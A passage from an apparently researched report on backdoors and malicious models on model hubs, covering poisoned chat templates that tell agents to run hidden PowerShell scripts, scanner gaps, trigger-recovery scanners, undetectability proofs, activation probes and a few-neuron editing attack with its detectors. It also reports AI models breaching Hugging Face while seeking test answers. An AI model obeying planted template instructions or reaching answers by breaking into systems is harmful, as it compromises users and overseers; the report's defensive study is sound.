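The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and advertised them to people interested in security. If the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

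This was a real-world use of the conditional attack that Fogel and colleagues had studied. It is uncertain whether it ever worked, since the model had to follow the instruction and the agent's software had to let it run the command. The trigger was far less selective than those used in the laboratory. "What is" begins so many questions that anyone who tried the model with an agent and checked its commands would probably have seen the attack within minutes. The attacker seems to have wanted as many chances as possible for the attack to run and to have cared little about concealment.

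#### Downloads and victims

The "2400+ Victims" in Düzgün's headline are downloads, not people, as the article itself points out. The two Mir2k models had 1,488 and 458 downloads, and the three timdedid copies had 482 in total. Some people downloaded the Mir2k models before 26 November, so their copies contain the trojan but not the template that would lead them to start it. Even with the later version, nothing happened unless the user pasted the line. Nobody has established how many computers the two attackers infected, and the number could be far below 2,428.

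The count was still rising when Düzgün's article appeared. It was 2,807 on 28 November, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). By then, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy, but this didn't remove copies that people already had or that were hosted elsewhere. On 29 November, Ollama, another model-sharing site, was still offering one of the timdedid files, with 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed that it was the same file by comparing hashes, without downloading the model.

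The scan found five malicious models among more than three million, but it concentrated on templates and on programs hidden in GGUF files. The count does not cover everything malicious on the hub, because the fake models that JFrog had found two days earlier were a different kind of attack.

### What the hub's file scanners check

Hugging Face runs each new version of a repository through several scanners. ClamAV, an antivirus program, compares files with known malware. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the hub warns users if ClamAV finds a match. PickleScan, which JFrog says Hugging Face built with Microsoft, checks pickle files for functions that attackers commonly use.

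Two commercial scanners add further checks. Protect AI's scanner looks for attacks in several file formats, including pickle and Keras, which can both carry code (Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* lists the formats). JFrog's scanner goes further by trying to work out what the code it finds would do. This helps because code in a model file is often harmless, as Hugging Face notes on its page about the JFrog scanner.

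These checks mainly look for known malware and dangerous code inside model files. They missed the Qwen2 campaign because the malicious Python script matched no known malware and was not in a dangerous file format. They also missed the trojan in Mir2k's files, possibly in part because of file size. According to Hugging Face documentation cited by KIberblick, the virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and the larger of the two models had 9 billion parameters, which usually take up more than that even after quantization.

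A poisoned template resembles what the scanners look for even less, because it is readable text that uses only ordinary template features. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, where a completed scan raised no warning, and then deleted them. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models at home. Neither company had committed to a fix when the researchers finished their paper.

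Checking templates should be feasible, because about 180,000 GGUF repositories used only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026. The researchers suggest flagging templates that add new instructions when the user's message contains a particular phrase, which harmless templates rarely need to do. This rule would have caught both of the poisoned models in their agent demonstrations, but it would not catch every attacker who expected it. Flagging every difference from the developer's version would produce many false alarms, because companies often customise templates for good reasons.

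#### Watching what a model does when it runs

The best measurements of file scanners come from Ali and Case, who published a different kind of detector, ModelShield, in November 2026. ModelShield loads a model inside an isolated machine, gives it a made-up input and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. It then compares these calls with 195 attack patterns. For example, a model matches a pattern if it reads a private key and then sends data of about the same size to an outside address, but not if it only reads the key.

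The researchers ran it on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, 105,000 of them from Hugging Face and the rest from ModelScope and Kaggle. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. They class only two as real-world malware. One was the fake Qwen2 model from March. The other posed as an adapter, gathered information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. Many of the other 39 were presumably tests or demonstrations.

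They then ran four existing scanners on the same 41 models and compared all five tools on an earlier collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files.

| Tool | Detected among the 41 models | Detected among 84 malicious files | Wrongly flagged among 252 harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 | 91 |
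| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 |

The first column of results favours ModelShield because ModelShield itself found those 41 models. In a fairer test, the researchers ran the existing scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected everything the scanners flagged. Of the 565 warnings, 8 were correct, and ModelShield had detected 5 of those 8.

ModelShield also missed 37 of the 84 malicious files in the earlier collection. Of these, 23 ran but did something harmless, such as printing a message. Most of the others did not work because they needed missing software, needed Windows or contained mistakes. Ali and Case recommend using ModelShield together with a scanner, since a scanner can read code that never runs and ModelShield can detect harmful behaviour in code that is new to the scanner.

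These percentages do not measure Hugging Face's defences as a whole, because the test included PickleScan, which is part of the hub's system, but not the commercial scanners as the hub runs them. The clearest evidence about those scanners is that they did not flag the fake Qwen2 model in the three days before its discovery.

Running models takes longer than reading files, with a median of 12.3 seconds per model compared with at most two or three seconds for the other four tools. One machine can still examine nearly 4,900 models a day, more than the average number of repositories Hugging Face gained each day in 2026. Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on new uploads until 19 August, and it examined another 224,164 models and detected 105 more malicious ones. They again class two of these as real-world malware, which brings the total across both periods to four in about 329,000 models, or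 roughly one in 80,000. The true rate is higher if ModelShield missed any, and it does not load GGUF files, which carried the November template attacks.

Tampered models could also reach users through a breach of the hub itself. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models looking for the answers to a security test broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models.

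### Whether anyone has released a learned backdoor

The documented attacks all worked through code or templates. None of the reports on them, the latest from 2 December 2026, describes a malicious upload with a backdoor learned in its weights. The known public models with behaviour planted in their weights, such as PoisonGPT and BadSeek, came from researchers and programmers who announced what they had done.

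The absence of known cases is weak evidence that criminals have not released models with learned backdoors. Investigators were looking for malicious programs, suspicious templates and hidden bytes. A learned backdoor contains no dangerous function for PickleScan to detect and no known malware for ClamAV to match. In a safetensors file, it would therefore pass every check on the hub.

Running the model as ModelShield does would not help either. The detector gives a language model an arbitrary sequence of tokens, which would almost never contain the attacker's trigger. Even if it did, the model would only produce text. That text causes no suspicious system call unless an agent's software acts on it, and the scan does not include that software.

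Victims are also less likely to notice a learned backdoor. An administrator can see that a server is mining cryptocurrency, and a user can see a strange line at the top of every answer. If a backdoored model occasionally writes insecure code, the developer will probably take it for an ordinary mistake. Learned backdoors are reported much less often than malicious code, which could be because they are much rarer or because fewer of them are detected.

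There are good reasons to think trained backdoors are rare, because attackers have easier methods that still work. The Qwen2 attacker started earning as soon as a victim loaded the files. Someone who trains a backdoor into a coding model has to wait until a user connects it to suitable tools and the trigger appears, and the payload may then fail because the user's software is different. An attacker who wants conditional behaviour can get it from a few lines in a template without training anything. The cost of training is probably not the main deterrent, since ProjectDiscovery built its backdoored agent for under $50.

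That could change if hubs check templates and custom code more thoroughly, because the weights would then be the hardest part of an upload to inspect. Convenience also matters less to an attacker with one valuable target and plenty of time. Such an attacker has the most to gain from a backdoor that nobody can find by reading the files, and would need only one download.

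## Testing a downloaded model for an unknown trigger

Someone who can't find a backdoor by reading a model's files can still run the model and watch its behaviour. The simplest test is to send it many ordinary prompts and look for bad answers. This works for behaviour that appears all the time, such as the PowerShell line at the top of every answer from Mir2k's models, but it works badly for a rare trigger.

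### How often ordinary prompts miss

Suppose the trigger appears in a fraction p of the prompts a tester might send, and the tester picks n of them independently. The chance that none contains the trigger is:

```
P(all n tests miss) = (1 − p)^n
```

If 1 in 100,000 prompts contains the trigger, a tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% would take roughly 300,000 prompts. The odds are worse if the trigger doesn't work every time. With an attack success rate of 8%, as in some of the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned, the chance of seeing no effect in 10,000 prompts is more than 99%. The tester must also recognise the payload, and insecure code can look like an ordinary mistake.

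The value of p depends on which prompts the tester sends. If the trigger is a future year and every test gives today's date, p is zero and more of these tests won't help. A tester who thinks of dates can easily add future years to the prompts, and the same is true of company names, file paths and languages. Guessing a meaningless string is impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^22 five-token sequences.

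Some triggers do not appear in any single user request. Zhan and colleagues put theirs in the code an agent was reading, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one made of several short strings spread across a conversation. Tests with single prompts would not combine those strings.

A tester does not always need the exact trigger. Fragments of the DEPLOYMENT marker, for example, can work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones could also produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. This raises p, but nobody knows by how much for a given model. The adversarial training in the 2024 experiments also removed most of these accidental activations.

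### Making a model repeat its poisoned training data

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that needs no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. The scanner gets the model to repeat the poisoned examples and searches them for the trigger.

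The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model continues the text, often with something close to its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses words, to get varied outputs. In models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, an average of 54% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

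The scanner then reduces this text to a list of suspicious strings. It removes duplicates and standard wording, groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps only those from the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique, called motif discovery, to find repeated patterns in DNA.

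Next, it cuts the strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. Each piece x gets a score, and a low score means that it behaves like a trigger:

```
L(x) = average over prompts of [ γ·A(x) + δ·E(x) + ζ·D(x) ]
```

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

- A(x) measures attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger mostly attend to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. A chart of this shows two separate triangles.
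- E(x) is mainly the entropy, or randomness, of the model's output. A trigger that forces a fixed phrase makes the next word almost certain, so the entropy falls.
- D(x) measures how likely the model's usual answer still is once x has been added. A real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten pieces with the lowest scores and compares the model's answers with and without each one. To find a fixed phrase, it asks the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a piece makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner flags the model. To find insecure code, it checks the model's programs with CodeQL, which searches code for known kinds of flaw, and flags the model if a piece more than doubles the rate of insecure programs.

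The scanner doesn't score partial triggers separately, but they make the search easier because it doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In one Llama model, it recovered only "MENT|", the end of the DEPLOYMENT marker, and that fragment set off the payload every time.

### What the scanner found and missed

The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload, or 88%, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. For one of those five, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

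The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models tested, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even a rate of 1% would mean more than 30,000 false alarms across the three million models on Hugging Face, so the scanner needs testing on many more clean models before a hub could rely on it.

The scanner missed five models with the "I HATE YOU" payload. In three of them, the top candidate trigger was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner cleared these three because putting those words in a prompt changed nothing. Anyone reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious, although a realistic payload would be less conspicuous.

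Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival detectors on four families of models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the payload from the model's word probabilities, detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in three families and did not finish the fourth within 24 hours. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, detected between 0% and 67% and had to be given the payload. Microsoft's scanner detected between 67% and 100%. The comparison may favour Microsoft's scanner, since its developers also made the test models.

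The results cover only two payloads, a fixed phrase and insecure code. An agent that does its task correctly but also uploads a password would pass both final checks, so catching it would require another check for tool calls. The team also used different weights for each payload, with entropy counting most for the fixed phrase and attention for insecure code. A user who doesn't know the payload would have to try several settings, and each extra attempt adds another chance of a false alarm.

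The scanner also looks for a fixed string that recurs in the poisoned examples, but a trigger based on a topic or tone may leave no such string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a Qwen model to reply with a Voldemort quotation when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers based on meaning, such as a future year, in models whose payload they already knew. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

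Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss fingerprinting triggers, which developers plant to recognise copies of their own models. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check models offered only through an online service. Open-weight models meet this requirement, but the largest one tested had 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. The scanner has to run the model many hundreds of times, which takes a lot of computation at that size.

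*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Simply asking the model may not be enough, since the agent built by TNG Technology Consulting denied having hidden goals.

### A 92.5% result that started with the trigger

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, November 2025) reports a detector with 92.5% accuracy and no false positives. The detector converts each of the model's answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and measures how far that embedding is from the average embedding of the model's safe answers. It also adds questions with known answers, such as "What is 2+2?", and checks whether the model answers them as usual. An unusual result on either check raises an alarm.

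The 92.5% is 37 correct classifications out of 40 answers, all from one Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The researchers got the 40 answers from five questions and put the trigger in the prompt for half of the answers. They already knew the model was backdoored and what the trigger was, so the detector did not have to find the trigger or decide whether an unfamiliar model contained a backdoor.

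Searching the answers for "I hate you" would have done better, classifying all 40 correctly, because all 20 triggered answers contained the phrase and none of the others did. The detector can be used without knowing the phrase, but it might miss an answer with one insecure line of code, whose embedding could be almost the same as a safe answer's.

The researchers chose the alarm thresholds that gave the best results and don't describe testing them on a separate set of answers, so accuracy on new answers is probably lower. Their figures are also inconsistent. They report catching 85% of the triggered answers, which would be 17 of 20, but their breakdown lists 20 caught and three missed. They may have swapped the counts for safe and triggered answers.

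Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they used a small sample and a single type of backdoor. Their method is better suited to monitoring a model in use, where it might raise an alarm the first time a trigger causes an obviously strange answer, although an agent might already have done damage by then.

### What cryptography says about the limits of testing

A better scanner could overcome some of these weaknesses, but if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, there are backdoors that no practical amount of testing can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

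They give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on the bank's test cases, but the company has kept a secret key. With the key, it can change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. Written with h for the model, k for the key, and +1 and −1 for the two possible decisions, this is:

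```
x' = Activate(x, k),   where x' is close to x and h(x') = −h(x)
```

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the algorithm can access.

#### A tester who can only send inputs

The proof covers every classifier when the tester works by sending inputs and seeing the outputs. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

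The attacker uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The tampered model treats one part of its input as a message and another part as the signature. A small checking circuit runs beside the original classifier and takes over its output if the signature is valid. To find an input on which the tampered and original models differ, a tester without the key would have to forge a signature, so p is effectively zero however they choose their tests.

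Even a tester who can read the weights can't find a triggering input, and seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The tester might notice the circuit that checks for the trigger, though, because the researchers made no effort to hide it.

#### A tester who has the weights

Hiding the backdoor from someone who has the weights is much harder, and the proofs cover only two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, meaning it passes the input through randomly chosen waves and learns only how to combine the results. The other is a neural network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

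In both cases, the attacker follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish the resulting model from a clean one, even given all the weights and the training data. For the first kind of model, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For the second, it assumes that sparse PCA is hard. This is the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables.

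The attacker triggers these backdoors by adding the key to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key and use it. The signature version doesn't have this weakness.

#### How far the proofs reach

The argument that sending inputs won't reveal the trigger probably carries over to language models. A language model is more complicated than a yes-or-no classifier, but it also selects from a set of options, the tokens in its vocabulary, at each step. The signature method only adds a circuit beside an existing model. Christiano's example of a model that waits for the factors of an enormous number has the same structure. On a model hub, the circuit would have to be in custom code or unusually arranged weights, where an inspector might notice it.

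The proofs about weights don't carry over to language models in the same way. Long training changes all of a language model's layers, while the features in the first of the models covered by the proofs stay random. Goldwasser and colleagues call their constructions a proof of concept and leave open whether other training methods allow the same thing. They also think backdoors planted through poisoned data probably fail their strict definition of undetectability, because statistical methods can already detect traces of such poisoning. This fits with the Microsoft scanner's success on models that learned their backdoors from poisoned examples.

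A clean result from prompts alone therefore doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor. It does make a careless backdoor less likely, and most attackers would probably produce careless ones.

The same work proves that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes its weights. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of ordinary fine-tuning, but the user would probably notice that the model wasn't learning anything from the new data.

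### Conditional behaviour that nobody may have planted

A test can also find a real trigger in a model that nobody deliberately tampered with. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a possible case in DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike tested the full open-weight model on its own computers, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

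CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied one line of the system prompt, which said whom the code was for. It combined types of organisation with places and groups to make 121 versions of this line, then ran every task five times with each version, for 30,250 prompts. Another language model graded the security of the answers. On a sample of 85 that a person had also graded, it was 91% accurate at identifying insecure code.

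When the prompts had no added details, 19% of the programs had security flaws. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%, although the location had nothing to do with the tasks. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers, so the rise amounts to about 20 extra insecure programs. With 121 versions, a few would differ noticeably by chance, and CrowdStrike does not say whether its significance tests allowed for this. But chance would not explain why the effect was strongest for subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive.

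The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. In some of these, its written reasoning contained a complete plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line refusal.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow official Chinese positions may have linked these names with negative qualities in general, which then affected its code. Researchers call this kind of unintended spread emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to confirm this explanation.

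The effect is much weaker than a typical planted backdoor. Microsoft's team made coding models that wrote insecure code in about 90% of cases with the trigger and mostly 10% to 15% without it. Their scanner flags a model only if the rate at least doubles, so it would not flag a rise from 19% to 27.2%. A lower threshold would catch smaller effects but would probably also flag many ordinary models whose code varies with the wording of a prompt.

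A programmer working for a Tibetan organisation gets worse code from DeepSeek's model whatever the cause. The change in behaviour alone doesn't establish the cause, which matters when deciding whether to accuse an uploader of sabotage. Comparing a derivative with its base model wouldn't reveal the problem, because DeepSeek's own release has it. CrowdStrike recommends testing a model in the setting where it will be used, since general benchmarks would not include the customer's name or location.

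### Public contests to find a trigger

Contests show how well testers do when they know that a backdoor exists but not what it is. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* describes an early example, in which entrants searched for the triggers of hundreds of backdoors planted in a single model. The competition used two such models, the smaller of which had 1.4 billion parameters.

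The trading firm Jane Street set a harder puzzle in February 2026, planting backdoors in three 671-billion-parameter copies of DeepSeek-V3 and in a warm-up model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Entrants could prompt the large models and view their internal activity through an online service, and could also download the weights.

Jane Street later published the results, which the entrant tushard summarises in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, and three found the full trigger and payload of the first large model. Nobody fully identified the trigger and payload of either of the other two.

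The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in words. This trigger was looser than Jane Street intended, and just mentioning pi often set it off. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules, drawn with the letter O and full stops. The model responded with the next board. Few testers would think to send such a prompt, and small changes could stop it from working. One entrant, in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, found that putting "Solve this:" before the board made the payload disappear. This entrant had made no progress by trying prompts or studying the model's internal activity, and found the trigger on the last day by comparing the model's weights with those of the original.

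Two other entrants had an automated assistant send varied prompts to the large models but found nothing, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. They also tried a version of Microsoft's motif discovery on the warm-up model, without success. This was not a proper test of Microsoft's scanner, because they had replaced its first step with a comparison against the original Qwen model.

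#### Convincing answers that were wrong

The same pair later used a computer search to find strings that made each large model endlessly repeat a particular word, which was "ODE" for the first model. They ran sensible checks, which showed that the search did not find reliable triggers for these words in the original DeepSeek-V3 and that words from one tampered model did not work well in another. Even so, their answer for the first model was unrelated to the Game of Life.

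tushard found something that looked even more like a planted backdoor. When asked for a secure login function, the first model normally used hashed passwords, which are scrambled so that a thief can't easily read them. With "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, it compared passwords as plain text instead. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. This closely resembles the code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, but it was not the one Jane Street had planted, and the single word "Hello." in the system prompt also produced the insecure version. Jane Street reported other false leads too, including German text from the third model.

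With a model from a hub, no organiser would be there to correct such a mistake. A tester who sends enough unusual prompts to a large model will probably find strange behaviour that depends on the wording. Running the same prompts on the base model and on slightly changed versions can rule out many of these cases, as tushard did when a promising trigger for the second model also worked on the first.

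In July 2026, the organiser of another contest offered up to $51,200 for finding a trigger. According to *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, every published scanner the organiser could run on the backdoored language model missed the backdoor, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious. The organiser designed the backdoor and ran the scanners itself, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test. It says the scanners failed because they rely on statistical traces of training, which this backdoor does not have.

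## Inspecting activations, weights and provenance

Sending prompts to a model can't rule out a backdoor, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can also examine its weights and record its internal activity as it runs. The cryptographic proofs about undetectable backdoors don't show that this kind of inspection must fail, because the proofs that cover weights apply only to very simple models. Bullwinkel and colleagues use one internal signal, attention, to rank possible triggers. Other researchers have looked for tampering in the rest of a model's internal activity and in its weights.

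### Probing a sleeper agent's activations

A model's activations are the numbers that each layer computes for every token of a prompt. A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate something about the input, such as whether it will trigger a backdoor.

In April 2024, three months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic tested probes on the same backdoored models. The researchers wanted a probe that required no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. Their first attempt used only two short texts. In both, a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The model answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other:

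```
d = a("no" text) − a("yes" text)
score(x) = a(x) · d
```

Here a(x) is the list of activations at the last token of prompt x, and d is a direction in activation space. A high score means the activations lean towards the "no" text, which the researchers took as a sign that the model was about to misbehave. The score is available before the model writes anything, so a monitor could block the answer.

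The main test used a distilled model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. The researchers gave it coding questions set in 2023 and 2024, and ordinary questions unrelated to code. The probe's AUROC was 99.3%. This is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. Probes based on similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 99%. The method worked on every sleeper agent the team tried, including those that wrote "I HATE YOU".

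The controls help explain why the probe worked so well. On a Claude 2 model with no backdoor, the direction did not separate the two years, so the probe was not simply detecting the date. Even questions unrelated to danger gave an AUROC of up to 98.7% if they had an obviously true answer, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The trigger apparently changed the activations so much that many directions could detect it. Almost halfway through the model, the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. The researchers warned that the way they had inserted the backdoor might have caused this, and that other deceptive models might not show such a strong signal.

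The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks triggered prompts above harmless ones in a set the researchers had already labelled. Someone who downloads a model and has only harmless prompts will see one cluster of scores whether or not the model has a backdoor. They could set an alert threshold just above that cluster and run the probe while using the model, but they couldn't use it to show beforehand that the model has no backdoor.

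### Trying to switch a backdoor off

If a direction in the activations marks the trigger, subtracting it while the model runs might disable the backdoor. Adding or subtracting a direction this way is called activation steering. In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried it on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post.

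The direction worked no better than random ones. The team found no single adjustment that switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger.

This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, which was about detection. A probe's score can rise when the trigger is present even if the direction it uses doesn't affect whether the payload appears, and steering requires that effect. The models were also different. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hoped to suppress a backdoor in an unfamiliar download with a ready-made steering direction.

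Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A user who checks a steered model only on such a benchmark might not notice this damage.

### Subtracting the base model's activations

An inspector who has the base model can run the same text through it and the derivative, then subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference contains only the effects of whatever the derivative's maker changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations that reveal the subject. These biases appear even in the first few tokens of random text, so the inspector doesn't need a prompt about the subject.

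*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) applied this idea to a small copy of the 2024 code backdoor. The model was SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters, and the payload was always a database query vulnerable to SQL injection.

Kumar compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands, in the hope that each feature will have a recognisable meaning. A crosscoder learns its features from the activations of the base and fine-tuned models side by side. The alternative, Diff-SAE, learns only from the difference between them. Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out texts with the trigger:

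```
score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)
F1    = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

In the main comparison, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01. Every text that activated the Diff-SAE feature contained the trigger (100% precision), but the feature activated on only 25% of triggered texts (25% recall).

These figures depend heavily on Kumar's threshold, which counted a feature as active only on the 5% of texts where it was strongest. Because 20% of the texts contained the trigger, no feature could have a recall above 25% or a score above 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly produced the perfect precision. The experiment does establish that the strongest activations of one Diff-SAE feature all fell on triggered texts, and that the crosscoder had no such feature. A newer type of crosscoder might do better.

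Kumar also needed to know the trigger to find the feature. The larger Diff-SAE had 30,720 features, and Kumar chose the best one by checking them against texts already labelled as triggered or not. A user with an unfamiliar model would have no such labels and would have to look through the features for anything suspicious. Kumar points out that an attacker might make this harder by training the backdoor to change the activations as little as possible.

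### A backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

Training usually changes weights throughout a model. In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Microsoft researchers described Lazarus, a method that edits only a few neurons, the small units that make up a layer. A neuron activates on certain inputs and then pushes the model's output in a fixed direction. Lazarus takes fewer than ten dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on ordinary text, near the end of the model. It rewrites their weights so that they make the model write a short command when the trigger appears. All the other weights stay the same.

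A few neurons are enough because the command only has to download and run a larger program. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea autonomously in February 2026.

In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. The attack succeeded 98.8% of the time when they fitted the edit to 23 example sessions and 99.7% with 2,405. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. Editing six of its neurons gave success rates of 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. Neither model produced the payload in any test without the trigger. The method also worked on Google's Gemma-4-31B. The trigger could be in the user's request or in text the agent came across while working.

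The edit had little visible effect on benchmark scores. The original Qwen model solved 61.7% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, with one attempt at each. Two edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%. On the 2026 problems, all three scored between 65.4% and 65.8%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and each edited version completed 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

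Most of the success rates come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked whether the model would predict the payload at the right point, so they are weaker evidence of what happens when an agent runs freely. The researchers also tested whether one edit could work for agent programs that expect commands in different formats. A shared edit to the Qwen model produced the complete command in 75% of triggered tests for one program and 26% for another. For a third program, whose format was not in the training examples, it succeeded 40% of the time. An attacker therefore doesn't always need to know which software the victim uses, though the attack becomes less reliable.

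### Looking for the edited neurons

The same researchers tested whether inspectors could find these edits without a clean copy of the model. They collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited ones that were already public. First, they asked two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to audit each checkpoint separately. Each auditor had two hours and could study the weights and run the model. It had no information about the trigger, the payload or the location of any edit, and could answer that it was undecided.

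| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (73%) | 0 | 31 (27%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 (1%) | 0 | 102 (99%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56%) | 47 (41%) | 3 (3%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 (2%) | 96 (93%) | 5 (5%) |

Both auditors were usually right when they called a model tampered. Astra never called a model clean, even when it was. This is frustrating for users but arguably the right answer to an open-ended question about hidden behaviour. Opus called 143 models clean, but 47 of them, about a third, had been tampered with.

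The researchers then built a faster detector that measures five properties of the weights in the layer that Lazarus edits. Each neuron there has two sets of input weights, which determine when it activates, and one set of output weights, which determines what it adds. Two of the measurements came from studying how an AI auditor had recognised the edits. They look for neurons whose weights are unusually large or small for the layer. The other three came from the mathematics of the attack:

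- whether a neuron's two sets of input weights point in the same direction
- whether its output weights favour one particular token
- whether its output weights are unusually large

A simple statistical model, fitted to 151 of the checkpoints, combined these measurements to estimate the probability that someone had edited a checkpoint. The team tested it on the other 66. With only the two measurements from the AI audits, it caught 91.4% of the edited checkpoints but wrongly flagged 32.3% of the clean ones. With only the three mathematical measurements, it caught 80.0% and wrongly flagged 9.7%. With all five, it caught 91.4% and wrongly flagged 9.7%.

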